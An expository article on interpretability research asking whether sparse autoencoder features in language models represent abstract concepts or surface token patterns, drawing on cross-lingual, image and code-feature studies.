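# Whether sparse autoencoder features capture abstract concepts or surface token statistics

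## What a sparse autoencoder extracts, and what would make a feature abstract

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger network as a sum of a few features from a long list it has learned. Researchers apply SAEs to language models because the models' individual neurons are hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a single neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. SAE features are usually easier to describe, but it is less clear whether they represent abstract concepts or surface patterns in the text. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reports a feature in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet that seems to represent a concept, since it is active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge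 in several languages and on pictures of it. But Bricken and colleagues, using much the same method on a smaller model, found more than a hundred features in one SAE that respond mainly to the word "the", each in a different kind of text.

### Tokens, layers and directions

A language model reads text as tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. For each token it holds a list of numbers, the activation vector, which each layer updates. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, every layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, so the vector after any layer is the token's initial embedding plus everything the layers so far have added (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). Attention modules bring in information from other positions in the text, while multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) transform the vector at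 one position.

Because of attention, a token's vector holds much more than the token's identity. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) projected activation vectors onto the space spanned by the vectors before them and found that a context of 500 tokens accounts for up to 80% of the variance. Even the vector for "it" can therefore carry information such as the subject of the paragraph and the language of the text.

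Two hypotheses describe how a vector might carry all this at once. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activation vectors, so adding the direction to a vector pushes the model's behaviour towards the concept, and the vector's projection onto the direction measures how strongly the concept is present. According to the superposition hypothesis, models store many more concepts than their vectors have dimensions. So many directions cannot all be perpendicular, but they can be nearly so, and the overlap does little harm as long as only a few concepts are present at a time. If both hypotheses hold, an activation vector is a sparse sum of a few directions from a very large set, each with its own strength.

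Barez and colleagues treat both hypotheses as useful approximations. Some representations are not linear, neurons with mixed responses can arise without superposition, and SAE-like methods can find readable features even when there is no superposition. Readable features are therefore weak evidence that the model itself stores concepts this way.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE takes one activation vector $x$, from one token at one layer, and computes

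$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x)\, d_i .$$

The left-hand equation is the encoder. It multiplies $x$ by a matrix of learned weights, adds a bias, and replaces negative results with zero (the ReLU function), which leaves one activation $f_i(x)$ for each of $M$ features. The decoder on the right rebuilds the vector by scaling each decoder direction $d_i$ by its feature's activation and adding the results. The set of features is called the dictionary, and $M$ is normally much larger than the number of dimensions. Bricken and colleagues decomposed a layer of 512 neurons using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. Templeton and colleagues worked on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet with dictionaries of up to about 34 million features. The average number of features active on a token, called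 the L0, was below 300.

Training adjusts the weights to minimise a loss, here in the form that Templeton and colleagues use:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\,\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i\rVert_2 \Big].$$

The squared term is the reconstruction error. The other term is a sparsity penalty on the total activation, weighted by $\lambda$. The penalty includes the length of each decoder direction because training could otherwise shrink every activation and lengthen every direction to compensate, which would lower the penalty without making the activations sparser.

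A penalty on the size of activations also pulls them below their proper values, so later designs control the number of active features more directly. TopK keeps the $k$ largest activations for each token and sets the rest to zero. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) applied it to GPT-4. BatchTopK (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024, *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*) instead keeps the $n \times k$ largest activations across a batch of $n$ tokens, so one token may use a single feature and another more than 80. JumpReLU (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024, *Jumping Ahead*) gives each feature its own learned threshold, zeroes any activation below it, and penalises the number of active features.

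All these variants share the expectation $\mathbb{E}_x$, an average over single token positions. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Token Scale* that every position in a training batch therefore has equal weight, so a comma counts as much as the word an argument depends on. No term links one position to the next, and Lubana and colleagues show that this amounts to assuming that the concepts at one token are independent of those at the token before. The objective therefore doesn't reward a feature for staying active throughout a topic, even one that lasts for pages.

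The formula also does not depend on what the text means. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide SAE with one active feature per token could reconstruct every vector perfectly by spreading its directions densely over the whole space, but it would have no interesting structure. If a dictionary contains abstract features, it is because a direction common to many texts happened to reduce the error efficiently.

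### A small example

Suppose that activation vectors have three numbers and that the dictionary has four features, with these decoder directions:

- the English token "rate": (1, 0, 0)
- monetary policy, as a topic: (0, 0.6, 0.8)
- the French token "taux": (0, 0.8, −0.6)
- heart medicine, as a topic: (0, −1, 0)

Each direction has length one. Let the encoder use the same directions as its weights, with no biases. A feature's activation is then the dot product of its direction with the vector, or zero if that product is negative.

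If the vector at "rate" in the sentence "The central bank raised its rate" consists of three units of the token direction and two of the monetary-policy direction, it equals 3 × (1, 0, 0) + 2 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (3, 1.2, 1.6). The four dot products are 3, 2, 0 and −1.2, and ReLU turns the last into zero. So two features are active, and the decoder rebuilds the vector exactly. The table also includes the French translation and an English sentence on another subject, with vectors built the same way.

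| Text (vector at the last word) | Activation vector | "rate" | Monetary policy | "taux" | Heart medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The central bank raised its rate | (3, 1.2, 1.6) | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| La banque centrale a relevé son taux | (0, 3.6, −0.2) | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| The nurse checked his heart rate | (3, −2, 0) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The monetary-policy feature should stay active in the French translation, which has the same content, and it does, at the same strength. The "rate" feature is inactive there, as it should be, because the English word is gone. The medical sentence contains "rate" again but is about a different subject, so of the features active in the first row, only the "rate" feature is active.

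The numbers are invented, but they also show which features the loss favors. If the SAE could use only one of these features for the first sentence, keeping "rate" would leave a squared error of 4, while keeping monetary policy would leave 9. The error is smaller with "rate" only because the token part of the vector is longer. A different dictionary could do better still, with a single feature pointing along (3, 1.2, 1.6). That feature would reconstruct the vector by itself, with a penalty of about 3.6λ instead of the 5λ for the two separate features. It would represent "rate" in texts about monetary policy, and would be sparser than the pair but tied to English.

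### From single tokens to latent variables

A feature of this combined kind is called a token-in-context feature, and it falls partway along a range. The narrowest features are those whose activation one can predict from the current token alone, like "rate" in the example. Features for short phrases are nearly as narrow. Gao and colleagues cite one that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". A token-in-context feature requires both the word and a certain kind of text around it. Bricken and colleagues describe one for "the" in mathematical prose, which raises the probability of nouns such as "denominator". A topic feature requires no particular word and is active across many tokens of a text on its subject. A feature for a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, is active whatever name or description the text uses for that concept.

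The most abstract features represent latent variables, which the model has to infer because the input does not contain them as words. Templeton and colleagues give a clear example from computer code. One feature is active on the function name "bar" when the code defines bar as adding two numbers, but not when it defines bar as multiplying them. The feature is also active when bar only calls another function that adds. The name is the same each time, so no rule about the current token could predict the difference.

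How abstract a feature is depends on whether it tracks content or surface form, such as wording, spelling, script, language or medium, and not on how many different inputs activate it. Bricken and colleagues studied a feature for Arabic script that responds to Arabic, Farsi and Urdu, and so to a vast number of different words. But it depends on the characters, so the same sentences in Latin letters should not activate it. The feature for the Golden Gate Bridge covers a far narrower subject, yet it responds to mentions of the bridge in different languages.

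### Three tests of an abstract feature

Several groups have proposed criteria for deciding what a feature represents, and for present purposes they come down to three tests.

The surface-form test changes the wording but keeps the content, and an abstract feature should stay active. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) require that a paraphrase that preserves the logic not substantially alter the activation of a feature that supposedly represents reasoning. Wang and colleagues give the example of backtracking, the abandoning of one line of thought for another, which reasoning models often introduce with the word "wait". A backtracking feature should also respond to "The route is blocked; let's return and try another", which expresses backtracking without that word. Failing this test is not conclusive, because a narrower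 feature may be active instead (feature absorption). For example, the Arabic-script feature missed several instances of the prefix "al-", and a different Arabic-script feature was active at exactly those places.

The cue-word test keeps the expression and removes the content, and a feature that represents the content should then stay inactive. "Please wait by the entrance", for example, contains the cue "wait" but no backtracking. Ma and colleagues likewise require that a reasoning feature not respond to "therefore" in a text that contains no reasoning. Because activation is a matter of degree, the result depends on the threshold chosen, and a weak response to a cue word is a much smaller objection than a strong one. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens and 81% of the tokens on which the Arabic-script feature was active, but that share ranged from 25% where the feature was barely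 active to 98% at activations above 5.

Neither test replaces the other, because a feature can pass one and fail the other. A feature that activates on "rate" only in monetary texts passes the cue-word test, since it doesn't activate on heart rates, but it fails on the French sentence. A feature that activated on "rate" and "taux" in any text would pass the translation test but fail the cue-word test, because it would also activate on heart rates.

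In the output test, researchers raise or remove a feature's activation inside the model and check whether the output changes as it should if the feature represents the concept. Setting or adding the feature's direction is called steering. Barez and colleagues divide the test into necessity (removing the feature removes the concept from the output), sufficiency (activating the feature alone produces the concept) and specificity (the effect matches that concept and no other). This evidence is valuable because, as Bricken and colleagues point out, SAE training uses only the activation vectors, not their downstream effects. A feature could therefore reflect a regularity in the text that the model never uses.

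A cue-word detector can still pass the output test if the output is scored carelessly. Ma and colleagues observe that steering a feature for "wait" may simply make the model write "wait" more often, which changes the style of what follows without showing that the feature represents backtracking. One has to score the output for the concept, not the cue word. If steering the monetary-policy feature turned a French text towards central banks, that would be evidence that the feature represents the concept, whereas more frequent use of the English word "rate" would not be.

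### Why the strongest examples cannot settle the matter

In practice, most descriptions of features begin with the passages in a large corpus that activate the feature most strongly. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes finding these passages and looking for what they have in common as the most direct method. Templeton and colleagues, for instance, illustrate each feature with passages from the 20 that activate it most strongly.

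If we did this for the features in the table with a corpus of English financial news, the "rate" feature would yield articles about central banks with the word "rate" highlighted, and the monetary-policy feature could easily yield the same articles. The two features differ only on the French and medical sentences, and the corpus contains neither kind. Real corpora are more varied, but in most writing certain words still tend to appear with certain content. For example, "wait" is common where a text backtracks. Ma and colleagues therefore treat a correlation between a feature and a kind of text as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

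A list of activating passages also can't show misses, where a text matches the feature's apparent concept but doesn't activate it. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) describes a partial remedy. A language model is given 15 activating passages for a feature and writes ten new ones like them, and the score is the number of new texts that activate the feature. Some features score low even though their examples are easy to interpret. This is still a weaker test than translating or deliberately paraphrasing the passages, because texts written to resemble the examples are likely to repeat their wording. Templeton and colleagues found it hard to quantify how reliably their features respond to matching text because they had no unbiased way to generate text about a concept.

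Reading the examples more strictly helps up to a point. Wang and colleagues count a feature as high-level only if at least six of ten strongly activating passages, all from different documents, share a stable concept and no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase, is enough to explain them. This test rules out features explained by cue words that a judge notices, but because it covers only passages that activate the feature, it cannot identify paraphrases that don't.

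A reader may also draw too broad a description from the list. Gao and colleagues give the example of a feature that activates on "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "the word stop" fits every passage that activates the feature, and it received a high automated interpretability score, which measures how well a written description predicts a feature's activations. But the feature does not activate on "stop" in other phrases, so those phrases never appear among its strongest examples.

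## Features shared across languages, scripts and wordings

Translation is a strong version of the surface-form test. An English paraphrase usually keeps some of the original words, but a translation into Russian or Korean replaces nearly every token and keeps the content. A feature that is active in both versions must respond to something they share, which is rarely the wording. Researchers can also use large collections of professionally translated sentences, so they don't have to write test sentences to fit the concept they are looking for.

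Translation leaves some surface text unchanged, including numerals, punctuation and many names. A translation test therefore also needs to compare the original with unrelated text in the other language, to measure how much features overlap without shared content.

### The Golden Gate Bridge in other languages

The simplest check is to follow a single feature across languages, as Templeton and colleagues did with their Golden Gate Bridge feature, which also responds to images of the bridge. They took the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in several languages, including Russian, Greek, Korean and Vietnamese, and removed any English in parentheses. In every example they show, the feature had the highest average activation of any feature in the dictionary.

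Names may explain part of this result. The Greek sentence spells "Golden Gate" in Greek letters, and the Vietnamese one contains "San Francisco" in its usual spelling. But the Russian sentence translates "golden" and "gate" into Russian, so a feature that matched only the English name, or its sound, would not respond to it. Since the opening sentence of an encyclopedia article always names its subject, the check can't show whether the feature would respond to a description that leaves the name out. Templeton and colleagues call it a basic check, and it covers one feature they selected for its clear meaning.

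### Number, gender and tense

Grammatical concepts are a better test in this respect, because they aren't tied to a name that stays the same across languages. English usually marks a plural noun with "-s" and Turkish with "-ler" or "-lar", while in spoken French the article often marks the plural. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) looked for features that represent such concepts in Llama-3-8B, whose training text was more than 90% English, and Aya-23-8B, which was built to support 23 languages. They trained an SAE on the residual stream at layer 16 of each model, using 250 million tokens of mostly English text.

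To find the relevant features, they first trained simple classifiers on the models' activation vectors. Each classifier covered one concept in one language, such as gender in French, and learned from sentences that linguists had annotated for grammar. The next step was to estimate how much each SAE feature influenced each classifier, with a method called attribution patching:

$$\text{estimated effect} = \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\,\big(a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}}\big).$$

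Here $m$ is the classifier's output and $a$ is the feature's activation, which is $a_{\text{clean}}$ on the original input and $a_{\text{patch}}$ on a contrasting one. The product approximates how much the output would change if the activation switched from one value to the other. Brinkmann and colleagues combined the derivatives at ten points between the two values to make this estimate more accurate. They then kept the 32 most influential features for each classifier and compared these lists across languages.

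The lists for one concept overlapped by up to 50%. One feature was among the most influential for gender in all 15 languages that have it. Although Llama-3-8B was trained mostly on English, it showed about as much overlap as Aya-23-8B. The features were also fairly specific to their concepts. The lists for two different grammatical values, such as past tense and plural number, shared 13.9% of their multilingual features on average. Masculine and singular shared 40.6%, which makes sense because a word like French "il" marks both.

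Brinkmann and colleagues then removed features and retested the classifiers. When they removed every feature that was influential in at least two languages, the average performance of the Llama classifiers fell to 61%, which they describe as near chance. Some of these features could be shared only by similar languages, such as French and Spanish. But removing only the most widely shared quarter of them lowered performance almost as much, to 64%. So most of the information the classifiers used came from features that are active in many languages.

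This does not show whether the language model itself uses the features, because the classifiers are separate programs that read its activations. To test this more directly, Brinkmann and colleagues had the model translate sentences between English, French, German and Turkish while they set one feature to a multiple of its highest recorded activation. If the feature represents past tense, a present-tense sentence should come out in the past tense, whatever the target language. They ran 64 examples per setting and used the classifiers, on a fresh pass without the intervention, to judge whether the translation had changed. Changing one feature was often enough to change the intended property and rarely changed the others, but for some concepts one feature was often not enough. They also had to tune the intervention's strength for each concept and language, and some interventions produced degenerate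 text.

These edits are good evidence that some features represent grammar rather than particular words, but it is harder to judge from this study how common such features are. An SAE trained mostly on English probably learns few features specific to Turkish grammar, which may partly explain why Turkish sentences activate features shared with English.

### Changing one property at a time

Translating a sentence into a language with another alphabet changes its script, language and wording at once. Serbian makes it possible to change only the script, because its speakers use both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet, and a fixed rule converts one into the other without loss. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) uses this property in an experiment with 300 professionally translated sentences from news, instructional and travel texts, in English, Russian, Serbian Cyrillic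 and Serbian Latin. Each sentence has a paraphrase, which native speakers checked and corrected where necessary, and an unrelated partner of similar length in the same language and script.

Karne ran these texts through Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, and applied an SAE with 16,384 features at each of its 62 layers. For each text, the study records the set of features active on the final token. The overlap of two such sets, $A$ and $B$, is the Jaccard index:

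$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

The index is the number of features active in both texts divided by the number active in at least one. At layer 31, a text activated about 22 features on average. If an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase each activate 22 features and share 12, they activate 22 + 22 − 12 = 32 different features together, so the index is 12/32, or about 0.38. An index near 0.4 means that more than half of each text's active features are also active in the other. With 5 shared features the index would be 5/39, or 0.13, and with 16 it would be 16/28, or 0.57.

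The table gives the averages over all layers.

| What differs | Texts compared | Mean Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|
| Script | Serbian Cyrillic and the same sentence in Serbian Latin | 0.73 |
| Wording | English sentence and English paraphrase | 0.63 |
| Language | Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | 0.50 |
| Script, language and wording | English sentence and Russian paraphrase | 0.39 |
| Script, language, wording and meaning | English sentence and unrelated Russian sentence | 0.13 |

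The last two rows matter most for abstraction. The Russian texts in both rows differ from the English in script, language and wording, but only the paraphrase has the same meaning, and its overlap with the English is three times as high as that of the other Russian text. In the first two rows, changing the alphabet of a Serbian sentence altered the active features less than paraphrasing did in English, even though changing the alphabet replaces nearly every token and a paraphrase can keep some of the original words.

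Karne repeated the comparisons on two smaller Gemma models and on Llama-3.1-8B with SAEs from a different group. The overall pattern held, although overlaps in the Llama model were lower, at 0.48 for script. A dictionary 16 times as wide also lowered the overlaps without changing their order.

The small effect of script may be limited to languages with two established alphabets. Karne cites 2026 work by Verma and colleagues, which found that writing a non-Latin language in Latin letters activates a largely different set of features. Such romanised text is rare, so the experiment changed how familiar the text was as well as its script. Serbian partly avoids this problem because a model will have seen ordinary text in both of its alphabets.

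### Layers and model size

In Karne's comparison of English sentences with Russian paraphrases, feature overlap dropped in the first layer or two, rose to a peak of 0.57 in the lower-middle layers and then declined. A natural explanation is that the first layers assemble words from tokens, while the last ones predict the next token, which belongs to a particular language and script.

Anthropic reported a similar pattern in its model Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. Its researchers used a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that also has sparse features but predicts an MLP's output from its input instead of reconstructing a single vector. In the cross-layer version, each feature can also contribute to the outputs of later layers. The researchers took paragraphs on a range of topics, along with their French and Chinese translations, and compared the sets of features active anywhere in each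 text. Overlap was highest in the middle layers and lowest in the earliest and latest layers. It was also higher in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, and the increase was especially clear for English–Chinese and French–Chinese, the pairs that don't share an alphabet.

The same research shows that a feature can be active in several languages without mattering equally in each. The researchers asked a model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and identified 27 features in groups that seemed multilingual. Of these, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 influenced the answer enough to appear in the simplified diagrams for all three.

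Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, tested whether languages share features because a model trained mostly on English converts the others into English. They trained small models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, varying the English share from 90% to 20%, and one further model on no English. They scored each feature by how evenly its activity was spread across languages. Middle-layer features scored highest in every 12-layer model, including the one without English, where the score peaked at layers 5 and 6. Four-layer models had no such peak. They also trained the transcoders on equal amounts of activity from each language, which answers the concern about Brinkmann and colleagues' mostly English SAE. However, the score doesn't compare translations, so a feature that responded to commas in all five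 languages would score as highly as one for a concept.

If much of the middle of a model is common to all languages, something else must represent which language to write in. Harrasse and colleagues found that a small number of late-layer features hold much of this information. Many are active on 50% to 100% of the tokens in their language. Replacing one language's features with another's made words in the second language much more likely, but a fully correct prediction usually required further changes.

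Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, searched for such features directly in Llama 3.2 1B, using SAEs on the MLP outputs of every layer. For each feature they measured the probability of activation in 15 languages and rescaled these probabilities to sum to one, giving $p_1, \dots, p_{15}$. They then computed the entropy

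$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{15} p_k \ln p_k .$$

Entropy ranges from zero for a feature active in only one language to ln 15, or about 2.7, for a feature equally active in all 15. To count as language-specific, a feature also had to be active on more than 10% of tokens and in at least 98% of the examples in its language, and less than half as often in any other language.

Only 540 of about two million features qualified, most of them in the middle to late layers. Many of the others may also be specific to one language. A feature for one uncommon French noun, for example, would fail the frequency requirement even if it never responded to another language. The search identifies a small set of features for the general character of a language, such as its function words, phrase structure or conversational style. Suppressing them made the model worse at predicting text in that language, with little effect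 on most other languages. Like the Arabic-script feature in the previous section, these features cover many different inputs but depend on surface form.

Andrylie and colleagues found that features common to at least nine of the languages were concentrated in the early to middle layers. This matches the other studies' results for the later layers but not for the earliest ones, where Harrasse and colleagues found mostly language-specific features and Karne found a brief drop in overlap. The difference may come from how the studies measured sharing, since Andrylie and colleagues counted only frequently active features, and the early layers contain features for punctuation and other elements that many languages use.

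### Names, numbers and punctuation

Punctuation alone can't explain the rise in overlap from 0.13 to 0.39 in Karne's results. The study reads features only at the final token, which is normally a full stop in all four versions, so features for full stops or sentence endings would overlap whatever the sentence says. But the unrelated Russian sentences normally end with a full stop too, and their overlap with the English was only 0.13.

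The labels of the overlapping features nevertheless suggest that much of the overlap isn't about topic. For features at four layers, Karne collected labels from Neuronpedia, a public directory where language models write a short description of each feature based on the passages that activate it most. Another language model then sorted the labels into those that describe content and those that describe spelling, formatting, particular tokens or a language. At layer 16, a feature was active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase in 4,777 cases, or about 16 per sentence. Features with content labels accounted for 1,072 of these cases, fewer than four per sentence. At layer 53, they accounted for about half (1,392 of 2,880).

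These proportions are rough because the labels are unreliable. The other features probably do not respond only to generic punctuation, since they would then have been active on the unrelated sentences too and raised the baseline. Some may track properties other than topic that a sentence shares with its translation, such as containing a list or ending in a quotation. A high Jaccard index therefore cannot be read as a count of abstract concepts.

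Names and numbers are harder to rule out as an explanation for the overlap. The instructions for the paraphrases were to keep proper nouns, numbers and technical terms, so a sentence about Kennedy still mentions him in the Russian version, while the unrelated sentence it is compared with does not. "Kennedy" and "Кеннеди" share no encoded characters, so a feature that responds to both does link two surface forms. But it might link only the two spellings of the name, which would be little evidence that the model represents what the sentence says about Kennedy. Loanwords raise the same problem. The most direct test would have been to measure the overlap again after removing names, numbers and loanwords, but Karne didn't do this.

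Similar spelling, names and loanwords are unlikely to explain all of the sharing across languages. In Anthropic's comparison, the larger model made especially clear gains on language pairs with different alphabets, whereas similar spelling should help English and French far more than English and Chinese. Names and loanwords are even less likely to explain the grammatical features, because they have no fixed tense and most can occur in both singular and plural sentences.

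Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a later experiment that addressed another possible artifact. The overlap in active features between translations increased with the length of the text. This could happen because the model builds up a fuller representation of the content as it processes more text, or because the measure picks up weak, spurious activations and features for position in the text. To separate the two explanations, the researchers compared only the first and last sentences of matching English and French paragraphs. The last sentences overlapped more than the first, even though they were not longer on average. In unrelated paragraphs, the last sentences overlapped less than the first. Position and spurious activations should affect related and unrelated paragraphs alike, so the results favor the explanation that the model builds up a fuller representation. Anthropic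 presents the work as preliminary, and it doesn't separate names from other content, since a name from the first sentence can still influence the features active in the last.

### Where shared features fail

A high average overlap can also hide individual features that respond to a concept in some languages but not in others. Karne checked this using the features that had content labels and were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase. A feature that represents the content should also be active on other versions of the sentence. The table shows how often these features were inactive on those versions.

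| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian Latin | Serbian Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

Part of the difference between English and Serbian comes from the way Karne chose the features. Each had to be active on one English and one Russian version, so it was likely to be active on other English and Russian versions too. The comparison between the Serbian alphabets avoids this problem because neither was used in the selection. The two Serbian versions have the same words and meaning, yet by layer 53 the features were inactive on the Cyrillic version 1.35 times as often as on the Latin one. For example, a feature labelled "Olympic athletes" was active on a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier in English, Russian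 and Serbian Latin, but not in Serbian Cyrillic.

The order of the columns matches how common each kind of text probably is in training data. English is the main language of about 40–45% of pages in recent versions of Common Crawl, a large web archive. Russian accounts for 6–7% and Serbian for less than 0.3%, and most Serbian text online seems to be in the Latin alphabet. Karne treats training frequency as a likely but unproven explanation for the order, since the experiment didn't vary the training data.

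Sin, Huseynov and Zhang (2025), in *Uncovering Cross-Linguistic Disparities in LLMs using Sparse Autoencoders*, found a similar disadvantage in Gemma-2-2B by measuring how strongly features were active. They translated English phrases that strongly activated a feature into nine other languages. Average activations in Indonesian, Catalan, Marathi, Malayalam and Hindi were 26% lower than in Chinese, Russian, Spanish and Italian at layer 6, and 20% lower at layer 25. This gap narrowed somewhat with depth, whereas Karne's widened, but the two studies measured different things. Some of the gap that Sin and colleagues found could also come from bad translations, because they used machine translation, which may be less accurate for the languages with less training data.

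The shared features still respond to content. Karne's content-labelled features were inactive on unrelated sentences 77–96% of the time, well above even the 35% miss rate in Serbian Cyrillic. But a label such as "political leaders" doesn't show that the feature is less reliable in one alphabet than in another. Anyone using the feature to monitor a model's conversations would have to test it in each language and script, and on reworded text, since the features missed even English paraphrases in 7–15% of cases. Separate tests are needed to find out whether features for reasoning still activate when text is paraphrased.

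Some misses are due to an inaccurate or incomplete label rather than the feature itself. Karne inspected 60 of the misses by hand and found that 92% of the labels at least partly described the feature's strongest examples, but only 58% of the missed sentences contained the labelled concept, even partly. In the rest, the feature had been active on the English and Russian versions for a reason its label didn't mention, so its inactivity on the Serbian version was not a failure to recognise the labelled concept. Karne didn't examine which features were active in place of the missing ones. A more general feature, or one specific to Serbian, may still represent some of the content the original feature missed.

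## Features shared across images, code and abstract discussion

A translated sentence still consists of words, and it often keeps the names and numbers of the original. A photograph usually contains no words, so a feature that is active on both a description and a photograph of the same thing has passed a stricter test of whether it depends on surface form. Computer code allows another kind of test, because whether a program contains an error, or what a function computes, is a matter of fact that researchers can change by editing a few characters.

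### Features trained on text that respond to images

Much of the evidence comes from three sparse autoencoders that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features. They chose the middle layer's residual stream partly to save computation and partly because they expected to find abstract features there. In the smallest autoencoder, 2% of the features were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. In the largest, 65% were dead, which leaves about 12 million working features.

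The SAEs' training data contained no images, but Claude 3 Sonnet accepts images, so the researchers could apply the trained SAEs to the activations it produces for pictures. Features for the Golden Gate Bridge, brain science, tourist attractions and transport infrastructure were active on matching pictures.

They also worked in the other direction, starting from a photograph of the Golden Gate Bridge and listing the most active features. Some features are strongly active on almost any image, so they removed those that were also active on a picture of the singer Taylor Swift. The Golden Gate Bridge feature then ranked first. Two features that each respond to descriptions of San Francisco and to the city's phone numbers came next, followed by a feature for landmarks and nature trails.

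A feature that detected only the tokens of the bridge's name would have nothing to detect in a photograph. The SAE could not have learned the connection during its own training, because that training included no vectors from images. The model must already represent the picture and the text in partly the same way. Coincidence is unlikely, because out of about 12 million features, the one that ranked first for the photograph was also the one that text about the bridge activates most.

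It is less clear what the picture and the text have in common. The model may recognise the bridge and then recall its name, so the feature could represent the name rather than the bridge. That would still go beyond the tokens in the input, but it would be a narrower kind of abstraction. Some pictures may also contain writing the model can read. Templeton and colleagues chose the images by hand, mostly from Wikimedia Commons, so their results don't show what share of features respond to images, or how often a feature misses an image it should respond to.

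### A feature for errors in code

The code-error feature, from the dictionary with 1 million features, shows how to narrow down what a feature represents. Templeton and colleagues first noticed it in a short Python program that defines a function with the arguments `left` and `right` but returns `left + rihgt`. The feature became active at the misspelt variable and stayed active almost continuously afterwards.

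At this point the feature could have represented the string "rihgt", misspellings in general, mistakes in Python, or something broader. The researchers tested these possibilities in turn:

- They made the same mistake in C and in Scheme, a language with a very different syntax. The feature was active in both, so it isn't specific to Python.
- They put "rihgt" into ordinary English, in directions telling someone to turn right. The feature was inactive, so neither the string nor a misspelling is enough to activate it.
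- They tried code with no misspelling, such as `1 / 0`, and a call that asks a function to repeat a message −1 times. The feature was active on both.

In public collections of text, the passages that activated the code error feature included text passed to a function that expects a number, attempts to write to an invalid memory address, and programs that exit with an error code. The feature passes the surface-form test because it responds to very different errors that have few tokens in common. It also passes the cue-word test because a misspelling that activates it in code has no effect in English prose.

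Templeton and colleagues then steered the model with the feature. They set the feature's activation at every token to a fixed value, expressed as a multiple of the highest activation recorded on the SAE's training data. They rebuilt the activation vector, added back the part that the SAE had failed to reconstruct, and ran the rest of the model as usual.

The model invented an error message for a correct program when the feature was set to three times its maximum activation. At minus five times the maximum, it responded to the program with the misspelt variable as if the mistake weren't there, giving 3 as the result of adding 1 and 2. When the researchers also added the symbol that marks a new line of code, the model rewrote the function with the correct spelling. They note that this last result depends on the details of the prompt.

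The feature could instead represent an upcoming error message rather than the error itself. The programs appear in console sessions, where a mistake normally leads to such a message. This reading fits both the invented message and the missing one, but it explains the corrected function less well. Even if it is right, the feature is still abstract, because the model has to determine that the program will fail before it can predict a message.

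Another limitation of the steering results is that interesting effects usually required activations outside the range found in the training data. Templeton and colleagues suspect this is because they changed one feature at a time, while related features normally change together. The experiments therefore show what a feature's direction can do when exaggerated, but provide less evidence about how much the feature contributes at its usual strength.

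### A feature for addition

The addition feature described earlier is active on the function name "bar" when bar adds two numbers but not when it multiplies them. It is also active at the end of an addition function's definition.

Templeton and colleagues compared two programs to rule out the simplest surface explanation for the addition feature, that it is active whenever a plus sign is nearby. Both programs define a function `foo` that adds and a function `goo` that multiplies, so both contain a plus sign and a multiplication sign. In one program `bar` calls `foo`, and in the other it calls `goo`. The feature is active on `bar` only in the first program. To produce this difference, the model has to connect the call to the right definition and carry over what that definition does.

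The researchers estimated how much each active feature, at its ordinary strength, contributed to the model's answer when it had to work out the result of code that adds. The addition feature was among the ten with the largest estimated effects. In a separate steering experiment, they gave the model a function that multiplies 1 by 2 and set the addition feature to five times its maximum. The model answered 3 instead of 2, then explained that the function returns the sum of its arguments. The model gave the correct answer for addition before it wrote the explanation, which suggests that the feature does more than make the word "sum" more likely.

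In the published examples, every function that adds has a plus sign in its own definition or in the function it calls, so the examples don't show whether the feature would respond to a function that adds by other means, such as counting upwards one step at a time.

### Instances and discussions of an idea

Code and prose can also be about the same thing but share few words. For example, a program with a security flaw rarely mentions the flaw. Templeton and colleagues report that a feature for unsafe code is active on both flawed programs and articles about security flaws, and even on pictures of people getting around physical security measures. A feature for backdoors, which are hidden ways into a computer system, is active on discussions of backdoors and on pictures of hidden cameras and of jewellery with a concealed USB drive.

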